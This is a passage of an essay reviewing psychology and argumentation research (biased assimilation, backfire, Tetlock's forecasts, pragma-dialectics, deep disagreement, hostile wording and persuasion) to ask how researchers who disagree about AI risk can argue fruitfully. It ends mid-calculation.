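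Parapsychologists and sceptics both gave higher ratings to experiments whose results agreed with their views. This bias seemed slightly stronger among sceptics, though the difference could easily have been chance. Koehler found the same bias in a related experiment with 297 graduate students in the sciences. In both experiments, the bias was stronger when people judged a study overall than when they judged particular features of its methods.

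Some of this bias may be reasonable. A sceptic who is almost certain that telepathy doesn't exist should suspect that a positive result came from an unreported error, just as listeners reasonably trust a speaker less after hearing an improbable claim. This would also explain why general verdicts moved more, since a general verdict can reflect hidden faults. But a sceptic who rejects studies because telepathy is improbable, and then counts those rejections as further evidence against telepathy, is using the same belief twice.

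Psychologists call this tendency to accept evidence that fits one's views and look for flaws in the rest *biased assimilation*. In the best-known demonstration, in 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave 48 Stanford undergraduates, half of them for the death penalty and half against, summaries of two invented studies. One indicated that executions deter murder and the other that they don't. The researchers varied which method went with which conclusion, so that neither conclusion always had the better study. Each side found the study that agreed with it more convincing, and after reading both studies, each side reported that its views had become more extreme.

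Edwards and Smith (1996) recount Lord and colleagues' view that people accept arguments they agree with at face value and scrutinise those they disagree with. This would make people better at finding faults in an opponent's case than in their own. An AI safety researcher who reads a sceptical paper line by line but only skims the abstracts of alarming ones could therefore go wrong even if all their criticisms were correct.

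Later research supports biased assimilation more strongly than polarization. The 1979 students reported how much their attitudes had changed, and people are poor judges of that. In 1993 Miller and colleagues found that participants said they had become more extreme, but comparing their attitudes before and after didn't show it. In 2020 Guess and Coppock reported three large survey experiments, on gun control, the minimum wage and capital punishment, in which people generally moved in the direction of the evidence even when it contradicted their views. A reader can therefore think a study is flawed and still be somewhat persuaded by it. Similarly, a colleague who responds to an argument with a list of objections may have changed their mind more than it appears.

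A simple remedy also works, at least on students. In a 1984 experiment, Lord, Lepper and Preston told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, which had no detectable effect. They told others to ask themselves whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had reached the opposite result, and this largely removed the bias.

### The backfire effect

Some psychologists and journalists warned that correcting people strengthens their mistaken beliefs. This idea, called the *backfire effect*, became popular after a 2010 paper by the political scientists Nyhan and Reifler. In their first experiment, 130 students at an American university read a mock news article suggesting that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. Some versions added a correction citing an official report that had found none. Conservatives who read the correction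 became more likely to believe that Iraq had had the weapons.

The backfire effect was inconsistent from the start. When Nyhan and Reifler ran a modified version of the Iraq test, conservatives as a group did not become more convinced that the weapons existed. A backfire did appear for a claim about tax cuts, but not among liberals who read a correction about stem-cell research.

*The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2019) looked for backfire on a much larger scale, testing corrections with more than 10,000 people on 52 politically divisive issues, where backfire should have been most likely. No correction reliably produced it. On average, people moved towards the facts, including facts that embarrassed their own party. Nyhan and Reifler joined Wood and Porter in further experiments, in which correcting false claims by Donald Trump made his supporters more accurate about the claims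 but hardly changed their opinion of him.

Researchers now generally regard backfire as rare. In 2021 Nyhan argued that false beliefs last mainly because the effects of corrections fade and people keep hearing the false claims from politicians and media they trust. Researchers can also mistake noise for backfire in small studies, because when people answer the same survey question twice, some of their answers move the wrong way by chance.

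All these experiments tested lay readers, using factual corrections that were mostly neutral in tone. Based on the results, a researcher has little reason to withhold a good argument for fear of strengthening a colleague's error, but the experiments did not test whether an insulting version of the argument could strengthen it.

### One funeral at a time

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because "its opponents eventually die" and a new generation grows up with it. People usually shorten this to "science advances one funeral at a time." If Planck were right, trying to persuade established experts about AI risk would be largely pointless, and researchers should address students instead.

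Planck's claim fits the history of famous theories poorly. Hektoen International, a journal of medical history and culture, summarises a study by Hull, Tessner and Diamond of whether younger scientists accepted evolution sooner. They analysed the writings of 78 scientists between 1859, when Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, and 1869. Among those who accepted evolution within the decade, age made no difference to how quickly they did so. The few who still had not accepted it after 1869 were almost ten years older on average than those who had, so Planck was partly right about the last resisters.

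Senior scientists were often the first to change their minds about plate tectonics. The sociologist Peter Messeri traced the publications of 96 North American earth scientists during the 1960s and early 1970s. Those who adopted the idea of moving continents by 1963, when most geologists still rejected it, were on average nineteen years further into their careers than those who had not. Younger scientists began to take the lead only after 1966, when new evidence from the sea floor, magnetism and earthquakes had made the idea respectable. Messeri's explanation is that supporting an unpopular theory is risky, and established scientists can take that risk more safely.

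The cognitive scientist Mercier argues that the vast majority of scientists change their minds when the arguments are good, citing cases such as plate tectonics, which went from speculation to textbook example in about a dozen years. But these cases are all theories that were eventually accepted, and historians can't easily count the correct ideas that experts dismissed and everyone then forgot. Geologists had also rejected an earlier version of the theory, Alfred Wegener's continental drift, for about forty years before a rush of new data changed their minds.

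The best evidence for Planck's principle comes from ordinary research rather than scientific revolutions. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared small fields of biomedical research that lost one of 452 leading scientists to an early death with similar fields whose leaders lived. After a death, the number of papers by the scientist's collaborators fell by about 21%, while the number by people who had never worked with the scientist rose by 8.6%. The rise was largest for the most influential papers, at about 38% for those in the top 1% by citations.

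Most of these newcomers came from other fields and worked on the field's central questions using ideas from elsewhere. The leading scientists had not generally kept them out by controlling grants or journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders did not want to challenge a star, and after the star died, close-knit groups of former collaborators sometimes continued to discourage them.

This evidence concerns who enters a field. Nobody measured whether any individual changed their mind, and the newcomers may have held the same opinions all along. Azoulay and colleagues say that studies have given little support to the idea that established scientists are slower to accept revolutionary theories. However, in *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, Packalen and Bhattacharya (2019) examined 20 million biomedical papers and found that younger researchers were more likely to build on new ideas.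 Papers with a young first author and a more experienced last author were especially likely to do so. But older scientists can believe a new idea without building their research on it.

### How experts explain failed forecasts

Experts find it harder to change their minds when the failed prediction is their own. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 specialists in politics and economics, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005. He asked some of them in advance how likely an outcome would be if their own understanding of the situation was correct, and how likely it would be if a rival's understanding was correct. From these two answers he calculated a likelihood ratio, which he could later compare with how much the expert's beliefs changed.

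Experts whose forecasts failed generally lost less confidence in their theories than their earlier answers required. They also had explanations. Tetlock sorted these into seven *belief system defences*, which can be illustrated with an expert who predicted in 1988 that the Soviet Communist Party would still be in power five years later:

- **The conditions were not met.** The forecast assumed that Soviet leaders would use force to keep control, and they didn't.
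- **An outside shock intervened.** Something beyond the scope of the theory upset a sound prediction.
- **Almost right.** The hardliners' coup of August 1991 nearly succeeded, and with more competent plotters the party would have survived.
- **Just off on timing.** The event will still happen, but later. This suits a failed prediction of change better, such as a forecast that Quebec would soon leave Canada.
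- **Politics is unpredictable.** No forecast could have been reliable, so a failed one proves nothing.
- **The right mistake.** Overestimating the Soviet Union was safer than underestimating it.
- **The improbable happened.** The forecast gave the party an 80% chance, and events with a 20% chance do occur.

Any of these defences can be true. The coup might have succeeded, and an expert who gives predictions an 80% chance should be wrong one time in five. Tetlock was suspicious because experts used the defences mostly after failures, and seldom said after a success that they had been almost wrong or just lucky. Experts who explained everything with one big idea, whom Tetlock called hedgehogs, were especially reluctant to change their minds. Those who drew on many ideas, whom he called foxes, came closer to revising their beliefs by the amount their own probability estimates implied.

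The psychologists in McDiarmid's study could not use such defences as easily as Tetlock's experts, who were protecting their own theories about events that happened once. The psychologists were judging other people's experiments, each with a stated effect and a large new sample, so "almost right" or "just off on timing" would hardly have made sense.

### When decisive data are scarce

Disputes about AI catastrophe resemble Tetlock's cases more than McDiarmid's, because researchers cannot repeat the arrival of advanced AI across many laboratories. Humanity's survival to 2100 would favour a 1% estimate of extinction over a 50% one by only two to one, while McDiarmid's typical disappointing replication provided evidence of about thirty to one. Someone who predicts catastrophe without giving a date can always claim to be "just off on timing", and someone who predicts safety can say after every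 near miss that the safeguards held. People can make the same excuses for failed forecasts about AI progress.

Experts can still choose nearer events to which their views give different probabilities, and commit themselves in advance, as Tetlock's experts did. Suppose the colleague, who puts the chance that advanced AI is on course for catastrophe at 5%, agrees with the researcher to test this view by whether an AI system causes a serious accident by 2030 by deceiving the people supervising it. The colleague thinks such an accident has an 80% chance of happening if advanced AI is on course for catastrophe and 40% if it isn't. If the accident happens, the colleague's credence in catastrophe should rise to about 10%. If it doesn't, the credence should fall to just under 2%.

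Even a well-chosen test would therefore leave the two far apart. They would need many such tests, or much more decisive ones, to agree, and until then they can mostly offer each other arguments.

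## What argumentation theory says about fair attack, anger and deep disagreement

Bayes' rule covers how far an argument should move the colleague, but not how the two should argue or what either may fairly say about the other. Argumentation theorists have worked on those last two questions for decades.

### What counts as a fair attack

The Dutch scholars Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed *pragma-dialectics*, a detailed theory of fair argument. They judge each move in a discussion by whether it helps the two sides settle their difference on its merits. They call a move that hinders this a fallacy, even if it contains no logical mistake.

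*The Pragma-Dialectical Approach to the Fallacies Revisited* (van Eemeren and Garssen, 2023) divides an ideal discussion into four stages. In the confrontation stage, the two sides find out what they disagree about, such as whether a safety plan would work. In the opening stage, they establish what both can take for granted. In the argumentation stage, one side defends its claim against the other's doubts. In the concluding stage, they decide whether the defence succeeded. If it did, the doubter should drop the doubt; otherwise, the defender should withdraw the claim.

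Ten rules go with these stages, and the first, the *freedom rule*, matters most for tone. Under this rule, neither side may stop the other from advancing or doubting a claim. Making threats or declaring a subject taboo breaks it.

A personal attack breaks it because the attacker is trying to rule out the opponent as someone worth arguing with. If the researcher says "You believe the plan works because your salary depends on it", the colleague hears no objection to the plan but loses some standing to defend it. Garssen (2008), in *Seemingly unreasonable Ad hominem fallacies and legitimate personal attacks*, concedes that the victim has usually spoken already, so the attack doesn't prevent speech. But it discredits the victim before the discussion has properly begun.

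Harsh criticism of the argument is different, because rudeness alone is not a fallacy in this theory. "This plan is garbage, because the second step assumes that the AI can't recognise a test" is hostile, but the colleague can still defend the second step. A critic who called the plan garbage and then refused to say why would break another rule, that people must defend their claims when asked.

Garssen gives two cases in which criticizing a person can also be fair. The first is when the discussion is about that person, such as whether the head of an AI company is trustworthy. The second is when speakers offer their own expertise as a reason to believe them. If the colleague says "I've seen the unpublished results, and the plan works", the researcher may ask how well the colleague understands those results, and may also ask about the salary, because the colleague is asking to be trusted.

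### How people judge personal attacks

Van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels (2009), in *Fallacies and Judgments of Reasonableness*, tested whether ordinary people share these standards. In the main experiment on personal attacks, 92 Dutch secondary-school pupils read 48 short dialogues and rated the last reply in each from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). In one scientific discussion, a speaker doubts that smoking causes lung cancer, and the other replies that the tobacco industry pays for the first speaker's research.

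| Type of attack | At home | In politics | In science | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: the opponent is ignorant, stupid or dishonest | 3.29 | 2.89 | 2.57 | 2.91 |
| Indirect: the opponent has a motive for saying this | 4.08 | 4.19 | 3.43 | 3.90 |
| "You too": the opponent doesn't practise what they preach | 4.92 | 4.77 | 3.66 | 4.45 |

Replies without a fallacy averaged 5.29. Science was the only setting in which all three attacks scored below the midpoint of 4. The pupils had read that scientific discussion is about who is right, not about winning people over, and they judged it by a stricter standard. None of them was a scientist. The researchers' closest group to professionals was 17 managers at a Dutch bank, who were harsher than the pupils and rated direct attacks in discussions at home 2.30.

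*The Conventional Validity Of The Pragma-Dialectical Freedom Rule* (2002) reports that the ranking also held in Spain, where direct attacks scored 3.01, indirect attacks 3.61 and "you too" attacks 3.99. But Spanish participants judged attacks in the home about as severely as attacks in science, and were most lenient about attacks in politics.

Van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels argue that the participants objected mainly to bad argument, not to rudeness. Their best evidence is a comparison of fair and unfair personal criticism. In one fair example, a speaker calls someone untrustworthy and, when asked why, says that the person has told the whole neighbourhood a secret. Both kinds of criticism were insulting, but 47 students rated fair direct attacks 5.08 and unfair ones 3.08.

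Another of their tests, in which 66 students rated both the reasonableness and the politeness of each reply, points the other way. When the researchers statistically removed the effect of politeness, the share of variation in reasonableness ratings associated with direct attacks fell from 33% to 3%. This suggests that people find it hard to separate an unfair attack from a rude one, but the size of the drop is uncertain because a computing problem limited the adjusted analysis to 18 of the dialogues. When 24 other participants explained their ratings, only 11% of the usable explanations mentioned politeness, but the researchers could not classify about a third of the answers.

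Philosopher Frank Zenker argues in *Why Study The Overlap Between "Ought" And "Is" Anyways?* (2010) that popular agreement with a rule can't show that following it resolves disagreements, a point van Eemeren and colleagues accept. He also calls the dialogues conspicuously simple. Ratings of how reasonable an attack is don't measure its effects on readers' beliefs or on their trust in either speaker, which other experiments have measured.

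Unfair attacks are harder to spot in real arguments. Van Eemeren and Garssen report two experiments in which people found direct attacks less unreasonable when the person attacked had been posing as an authority, because the attack then resembled a fair question about expertise. Unfair attacks can easily pass as fair questions in disputes about AI risk, since so many participants appeal to their own experience.

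### Whether arguing has to be a contest

Even a fair discussion in this theory has an attacker and a defender. The philosopher Janice Moulton thought her profession had taken this arrangement much too far. Her essay *A Paradigm of Philosophy* (Moulton, 2003; first published in 1983) criticises the "Adversary Method", the assumption that the best way to evaluate an idea is to expose it to the strongest possible opposition.

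Part of her complaint is that people mistake aggression for competence. She argues that hesitant, qualified speech can sound carefully thought out and win listeners over, but that people forget this because they associate aggression with power.

Moulton also thinks the method is bad at changing minds. Claims usually belong to a system of ideas, and an opponent who loses one argument can repair it or rely more on other parts of the system. The colleague's 5% estimate might rest on views about how AI systems learn, how companies behave and how often past alarms proved false. Refuting one of these views leaves the others intact. Someone who loses a public debate can also blame their own performance, and may even become more attached to a position they feel they defended badly. Moulton offers no experimental evidence for this.

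Vague ideas do especially well under the Adversary Method because their supporters can answer each counterexample by promising to deal with it once they have worked out the details. People who have criticised an outline of an AI safety plan may have received this reply.

Moulton prefers the *elenchus*, the questioning that Socrates practises in Plato's dialogues. The questioner looks for premises that the other person already accepts and shows that they conflict with that person's belief. The questioner succeeds by convincing that person, whatever an audience thinks. Moulton would also sometimes skip the opponent's individual arguments and show how other premises and data support a different system of ideas. She accepts adversarial criticism as one method among several.

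Trudy Govier, another philosopher, replied in 1999 that some opposition is unavoidable. Anyone who holds a claim thinks it is correct, and so thinks that people who deny it are mistaken. Arguing for the claim also means arguing against its denial, which seems to make those people opponents. Govier called this *minimal adversariality*. She distinguished it from *ancillary adversariality*, such as hostility, name-calling and dogmatism, which arguers can avoid.

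In *Reflections on Minimal Adversariality*, Govier (2021) admits that several of these steps are doubtful. A person may argue for a claim without believing it, just to see how well it holds up, and a critic who improves an argument is more of an assistant than an opponent. She still defends the central point, that supporting a claim commits a person to rejecting whatever contradicts it.

Other philosophers disagree about how adversarial argument has to be. John Casey thinks arguing always involves real opposition between people, because nobody chooses their beliefs, so a good argument changes a listener's mind whether or not the listener wants it changed. Stevens and Cohen (2020), in *Angelic Devil's Advocates and the Forms of Adversariality*, accept that every argument starts from some difference or doubt, but think conflict need not be important when people deliberate together.

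This dispute is narrower than it looks, because Moulton and Govier both want to get rid of hostility without making people hide their disagreements.

### Anger and the demand for calm

Govier originally recommended politeness, which proved to be the more controversial part of her view. *Aggression, Politeness and Abstract Adversaries* (Hundleby, 2013) argues in response that politeness won't remove needless aggression from argument. Feminist critics add that listeners penalise women for forceful objections they would accept from men. Govier now agrees that prevailing standards of politeness can't always serve as rules for arguing.

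Some philosophers defend anger. In *The Aptness of Anger* (2018), Amia Srinivasan argues that victims' anger at injustice can be fitting even when it harms their cause, which is the usual reason for advising them to stay calm. She considers anger apt if it responds to a real wrong and is in proportion to it. Victims may therefore have to choose between feeling what their situation warrants and doing what would improve it. Srinivasan considers this choice a further injustice, which she calls *affective injustice*.

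Critics call it *tone policing* when someone responds to how a person speaks instead of what they say. In a 1981 speech on racism, the poet Audre Lorde described a white woman at an academic conference who asked her to say how she felt, but not too harshly, or the woman wouldn't be able to hear her. Lorde wondered whether the obstacle was the harshness or the woman's fear of what the message would require of her. A listener can ask for gentler language while answering the claim without breaking the freedom rule, but refusing to consider the claim until the speaker calms down arguably breaks it, just as a personal attack does.

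In *Anger and Forgiveness* (2016), Martha Nussbaum argues against anger because it usually includes a wish for the wrongdoer to suffer, and suffering doesn't restore what the victim lost. She makes an exception for what she calls *Transition-Anger*, which moves at once from outrage to preventing further harm. Anger may also distort judgement. In experiments by Lerner and Keltner (2001), angry people judged risks more optimistically than fearful people did, so people who are angry about a risk may think it smaller than they would if they feared it.

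Srinivasan's argument is hard to apply to AI risk. Anger at a company's staff is apt if the company really is gambling with everyone's lives, but experts disagree about whether it is. A colleague who puts the risk at one in a thousand will see the anger as a mistake, and the anger gives them no new reason to think otherwise. Many of the people in these disputes are also well-paid researchers with large audiences, so a request for calm is unlikely to silence them. The argument fits better when someone with little power, such as a worker fired because of a faulty AI system, complains about a harm that has already happened.

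### Why reasoning may need an opponent

Moulton doubted that opposition brings out people's best reasoning, but Mercier and his fellow cognitive scientist Dan Sperber think that disagreement, at least, does. In a 2011 paper and in *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), they argue that reasoning evolved mainly to produce arguments that persuade others and to evaluate other people's arguments. According to this *argumentative theory*, people are biased and lazy when they argue for their own views, because they are trying to make the strongest case for one side and listeners will point out the weak spots. They are more demanding when they judge other people's arguments.

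Experiments by Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) support this. People solved reasoning problems and justified their answers, then evaluated an argument presented as another participant's, which was sometimes their own. Among those who didn't notice that the argument was theirs, more than half rejected it, and they did so more often when it was wrong.

Groups can also do much better than individuals. Moshman and Geil (1998) used a well-known logic puzzle in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Working alone, 9% of students solved it, compared with 75% of small groups. Some groups reached the right answer even though none of their members had started with it, so groups weren't just copying their best member.

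The puzzle has an answer that anyone can recognise once someone explains it, but questions about AI catastrophe do not. Mercier expects experts to have trouble with roughly this kind of question. His *When Experts Argue* (2011) applies the theory to specialists, who have more arguments available than lay people. This helps in a debate with informed opponents, because each side finds evidence that the other would have missed. When experts reason alone or with people who agree with them, the extra arguments mostly help them justify what they already believe, and they become more confident without becoming more accurate. The same can happen in any field where it is hard to tell good arguments from bad. Tetlock's forecasters fit the prediction, since those who relied on one big idea did worst on long-range questions in their own specialities.

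The theory therefore gives reason to expect good results from bringing together AI researchers who disagree, and poor ones when each camp reasons by itself. It gives less reason to expect progress on the question of extinction than on narrower questions, such as whether a particular test would catch a deceptive model, where one side can show the other its mistake.

### When no shared ground remains

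Mercier and Sperber's theory assumes that both sides can recognise a good argument when they hear one. Moulton notes that people who disagree about everything can't begin a debate, because they need some shared premises and an agreed idea of what counts as a good argument. In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985), the philosopher Robert Fogelin asked what happens when these are missing.

Fogelin says ordinary arguments take place against a background of shared beliefs and shared ways of settling disputes. In a *deep disagreement*, the background beliefs themselves clash. He borrowed from Ludwig Wittgenstein the idea that people judge evidence using a framework of propositions that they seldom test. One of his examples is abortion, where opponents can agree on the biology and still disagree about whether a fetus is a person. Fogelin concluded that no rational argument can resolve such a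 dispute, although people may still persuade each other by other means.

He did not count every bitter or endless dispute as deep. People can argue angrily for years over a factual question, and some fail to agree because they are stubborn or have something to lose.

Critics think he gave up too soon. Andrew Lugg (1986) replied that people who start without common ground can create it by talking. Richard Feldman (2005) pointed out that two people who find no way to settle a question can both rationally suspend judgement. That is harder with AI risk, because companies and governments have to act on some estimate in the meantime.

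Fogelin gave no checklist, but his account suggests questions that a reader could ask about any two people arguing about AI risk.

| Question | Sign of an ordinary disagreement | Sign of a deep one |
|---|---|---|
| What would change each side's estimate? | Both can name a result, and they agree which way it would count | Neither can name one, or each would take any result as support |
| What happens when an argument fails? | The estimate moves | The estimate stays put and a new argument takes the old one's place |
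| What counts as evidence? | Both accept the same kinds and dispute the findings | One accepts theoretical arguments about future systems, the other only track records |
| Whose judgement would both trust? | They can agree on some person or method | Each thinks the other's experts are disqualified |
| Would agreeing on the probabilities settle what to do? | Yes | No, because they value future people or technological progress differently |

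No single sign is enough to show that a disagreement is deep. For example, an expert may replace one failed argument with another for years to protect a reputation, and might stop disagreeing after a change of job. The third question is the most informative, because people who disagree about what counts as evidence can't use evidence to settle that disagreement.

Much of the dispute over AI risk is ordinary by these tests. Experts who mean different things by "catastrophe" can agree on a definition, and those who disagree about how fast AI is improving can wait a year for more evidence. The best candidate for a deep disagreement is whether abstract arguments can justify a high probability for something that has never happened. Forecasters who tried to resolve their differences over AI risk also encountered contrasting worldviews. Even here, the two sides share a good deal, including the rules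 of probability and most of the facts about current systems. The researcher could ask the colleague for a past case in which an abstract argument correctly predicted something unprecedented, and for another in which such an argument failed. Agreeing on why one succeeded and the other failed would give them some common ground.

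## What hostile wording does to persuasion and to trust

Hostile wording makes a speaker seem less competent and less trustworthy, but in the best experiments it hardly affects how much readers are persuaded. Experiments on rudeness have usually measured what readers think of the rude person. Fewer have measured whether readers still believe the argument, although that matters more to a researcher trying to change a colleague's mind about AI risk.

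### Rude speakers lose credibility

König and Jucks (2019), in *Hot topics in science communication*, had people watch a scientific debate online. One debater used either a neutral or an aggressive style, roughly the difference between "a series of methodological mistakes" and "a series of really dumb methodological mistakes". When he was aggressive, viewers trusted him less, found his information less credible and felt they had learned less. The researchers also introduced him to some viewers as a scientist and to others as a lobbyist. Viewers trusted the lobbyist less but did not find his information less credible.

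Part of the problem may be emotional language in general. *Effects of Positive Language and Profession on Trustworthiness and Credibility* reports a similar experiment on health advice in an online forum. Readers also trusted an author less for using positive instead of neutral language, and thought the author more manipulative and less sincere. So effusive language, like hostile language, may make readers trust a scientist less. *How to Communicate Science* (2024), a review of 171 publications on written science communication, recommends neutral language.

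*Testing the effects of incivility during internet political discussion* (Popan, Coursey and colleagues, 2019) found that incivility greatly reduced how rational arguments seemed, even when they were strong. The study used made-up forum discussions that were civil or uncivil and contained strong or weak arguments. According to *Study highlights how incivility can backfire in online political discussions* (Dolan, 2019), 356 people took part in three experiments, with conservatives judging liberal arguments and liberals judging conservative ones. Participants may have been quick to mark down arguments from political opponents. Judging an argument irrational is also different from being unpersuaded by it.

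Tkotz, Kienhues and colleagues (2021), in *Keep Calm in Heated Debates*, measured readers' opinions as well as their trust. They gave 222 prospective teachers in Germany one of two versions of a newspaper article in which two education researchers disagreed about an invented vocabulary-training program. Both versions contained the same arguments, but in one the reporter's verbs and adverbs made the researchers sound aggressive. For example, one researcher "retorted aggressively" instead of replying. Readers of this version rated the researchers lower on expertise (*d* = 0.27), integrity (0.65) and benevolence (0.76), meaning concern for others' interests as well as one's own. They were also much more likely to attribute the disagreement to personal conflict (0.97), but just as likely as other readers to think the researchers were citing different findings.

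Readers' opinions of the program hardly differed between the two versions. Asked on a scale from 1 to 100 whether a school should use it, readers of the neutral version averaged 63.0 and readers of the aggressive version 62.2. This is limited evidence that rudeness doesn't affect persuasion, because both researchers were rude in the aggressive version and they argued for opposite sides. If rudeness had made each of them less persuasive, the two effects would have cancelled out. A proper test has to change only one side's tone.

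Rudeness seems to damage trust mainly in the person who is rude. *The Effects of Political Incivility on Political Trust and Political Participation* (Van't Riet and Van Stekelenburg, 2022) combined 35 studies and found that incivility lowered people's trust in politics by 0.19 standard deviations, much less than the fall in integrity and benevolence ratings in the German experiment. The true effect may be smaller, since the paper also found signs that studies with clear effects were more likely to be published. The effect was larger for video than for other media, and in the United States than in Europe. In *Angry tweets* (Saumer, Maikovska and colleagues, 2026), a newer experiment with 297 participants, uncivil speech by politicians had no significant effect on young readers.

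### An insulting rebuttal still persuades

Schmid and Werner (2023), in *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism*, ran the most thorough test of whether hostility affects belief. They conducted four experiments with 3,226 American adults and preregistered the hypotheses and main analyses for each.

Participants read an exchange on an invented social media platform. One person spread false claims, and another, the advocate for science, explained what was misleading about them and added facts. Three of the experiments were about a vaccine against "dysomeria", a disease Schmid and Werner made up so that nobody would know anything about it, and the fourth was about genetically modified food. Before and after reading, participants reported their attitude to the vaccine or the food and whether they intended to get vaccinated or buy the food.

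Hostile comments made the same arguments as the neutral ones but added swear words, direct insults and words in capitals, so they combined hostility with personal attack. Schmid and Werner varied the two speakers' tones separately, and in three of the experiments some participants saw the false claims with no reply.

The table gives their pooled results as effect sizes. In the attitude and intention columns, a positive number means readers ended up more favourable to the vaccine or the food. The last column shows how readers judged the competence of the comments whose tone varied.

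| Comparison | Attitude | Intention | Perceived competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral rebuttal instead of no rebuttal | +0.53 | +0.42 | not applicable |
| Hostile rebuttal instead of no rebuttal | +0.39 | +0.34 | not applicable |
| Hostile rebuttal instead of a neutral one | −0.13 | −0.08 | −0.80 |
| Hostile false claims instead of neutral ones | +0.06 | +0.12 | −0.95 |

Hostility made the advocate only slightly less persuasive. If responses follow a bell curve, the 0.13 difference in attitude means that about 55% of people who read the neutral rebuttal had a better attitude than the average reader of the hostile one. The 0.80 difference in perceived competence means that about 79% rated the advocate as more competent than that average reader did. In the two largest experiments, a hostile rebuttal improved attitudes about four-fifths as much as a neutral one. Hostility was no more of a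 handicap for the person spreading false claims. Their insults made readers think much less of the comments but resist them only slightly more.

The word "trivial" in the title fits the result for intentions better than the result for attitudes. Schmid and Werner had decided that an effect below 0.2 would be too small to matter, and they could rule out an effect as large as 0.2 on intentions. For attitudes, the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 0.04 to a loss of 0.21, so hostility probably does some harm, possibly just enough to matter by their standard. One experiment with 521 people found losses of about 0.2 on both measures, but the other two, with about 1,200 people each, found smaller losses or none.

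Choices about wording usually have small effects. Schmid and Werner cite earlier meta-analyses in which the typical choice about message design had an effect equivalent to a *d* of about 0.2. By that standard, tone matters somewhat less than most choices a persuader makes about a message, and much less than whether anyone replies at all.

The dysomeria results are limited because the disease is imaginary. Participants had no prior opinion about it, had never defended one in public, and committed themselves to nothing by saying they intended to get vaccinated. But the results were similar for genetically modified food, which is a real controversy.

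### Political opinions and false headlines

*Uncivil yet persuasive?* (Vargiu, Nai and Valli, 2024) also measured opinions before and after a hostile message. In the Swiss experiment, 1,340 people read an online discussion arguing for one side of a disputed issue, such as whether to use transgender people's preferred pronouns. The uncivil version called the opposing view "insane" and "complete bullshit", and the civil version said other people might see it differently. In the American experiment, about 1,800 people read tweets by an invented candidate for Congress about whether teenagers should need their parents' consent for a gender transition. Overall, tone made no significant difference in either country. The American difference was 0.04, and a sample of that size would almost certainly have revealed an effect of 0.2.

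However, the American tweets persuaded hardly anyone in either tone. Afterwards, 74% of participants gave exactly the same opinion, 16% had moved towards the candidate's position and 10% had moved away from it. Rudeness could not have reduced persuasion much when there was so little of it. Schmid and Werner's experiments are more informative because their rebuttals clearly worked.

Vargiu and colleagues suggest that the civil messages may also have been less persuasive because they acknowledged other views, which could have made readers more comfortable keeping their own. This might have offset any harm done by the insults. The researchers had considered using neutral wording instead of civil wording, but pretest readers saw no significant difference in politeness between the neutral version and either the civil or the hostile one.

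An average close to zero can also hide opposite reactions. In the United States, uncivil tweets worked better on people with strong populist attitudes, but there was no such pattern in the Swiss experiment. In both countries, people who scored high on psychopathy seemed more open to uncivil messages they initially disagreed with, but the evidence was weak and could be due to chance. In Switzerland, but not in the United States, incivility made messages slightly less persuasive to people who already agreed with them (*d* = 0.12).

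In all these experiments, people read arguments addressed to somebody else or to the public. Martel, Mosleh and Rand (2021), in *You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe*, came closer to the colleague's situation by correcting the participants themselves. They showed news headlines to 2,228 Americans, of whom 1,589 said they would share at least one that was false. These 1,589 people then imagined getting a public reply from a stranger, which was either blunt ("it's definitely not true") or hedged ("it might not be true"). The researchers found minimal evidence that the wording affected whether people would answer, or whether they accepted or resisted the correction. People who scored higher on tests of analytic and open-minded thinking were more accepting of corrections in either style.

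The blunt reply contained no insult, so this experiment tested the effect of bluntness but not of hostility. It suggests that the researcher can tell the colleague plainly that a claim is false without losing much. Martel and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Bode, Vraga and Tully that compared uncivil, affirming and neutral corrections of misinformation and found that tone may not affect how well a correction works.

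Some studies have found that tone does affect agreement. Tkotz and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Nau and Stewart, in which people agreed less with verbally aggressive politicians, and a 2019 study by Jennings and Russell, in which civil discussion made people more willing to vaccinate their future children. A small real effect of hostility would produce roughly this mix of results, since some studies would detect it and others would miss it.

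There is also little reason to think that anger helps. *Meta-Analysis of Anger and Persuasion* combined experiments with 6,805 participants in total and found no significant overall effect of anger on attitudes or intentions. It did find a weak positive effect on behaviour (*r* = 0.15, or a *d* of about 0.3). But a campaign can make people angry about pollution, say, without insulting anyone who disagrees, so these results don't show that insults get people to act.

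### How trust can fall while belief barely changes

The formula for a partly reliable speaker implies that a listener who trusts a speaker less should also be less persuaded. It seems, then, that a fall of 0.8 standard deviations in the perceived competence of Schmid and Werner's advocate should have reduced persuasion by more than 0.13.

Schmid and Werner measured both trust and belief in the same participants, who had read the same comments, so differences in people or insults can't explain why the two results differ. Readers rated the hostile comments about two standard deviations less polite than the neutral ones, so the insults weren't too mild to matter. Vargiu and colleagues' Swiss discussion was a weaker test, with a difference in politeness of 0.83.

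Low statistical power explains some of the individual results. With 222 participants, Tkotz and colleagues had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 on opinions, so even without the problem of two rude researchers, they couldn't have ruled out a small effect. Low power doesn't explain Schmid and Werner's pooled results, which are precise enough to exclude effects much above 0.2.

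The best explanation is that the competence rating measures something different from the reliability in the formula. Schmid and Werner asked how competent the advocate's comments were. A reader can reasonably think that someone who swears at strangers has handled a conversation incompetently and still believe what that person says about vaccines. That reader's estimate of the advocate's reliability on the facts has hardly changed, so the formula predicts almost no loss of persuasion.

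This may also explain why viewers of the filmed debate found the aggressive speaker's information less credible, a result that otherwise seems to conflict with the experiments on belief. Gierth and Bromme (2020), in *Attacking science on social media*, cite several earlier studies in which lay people distinguished between what they found credible and what they agreed with.

Schmid and Werner's figures show how a large loss of competence can turn into a small loss of persuasion. In the experiment with 521 people, hostility lowered the advocate's perceived competence by about 31 points out of 100. Each point of competence went with about 0.13 of a point in readers' attitudes to the vaccine. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of about 4 points out of 100 in attitude:

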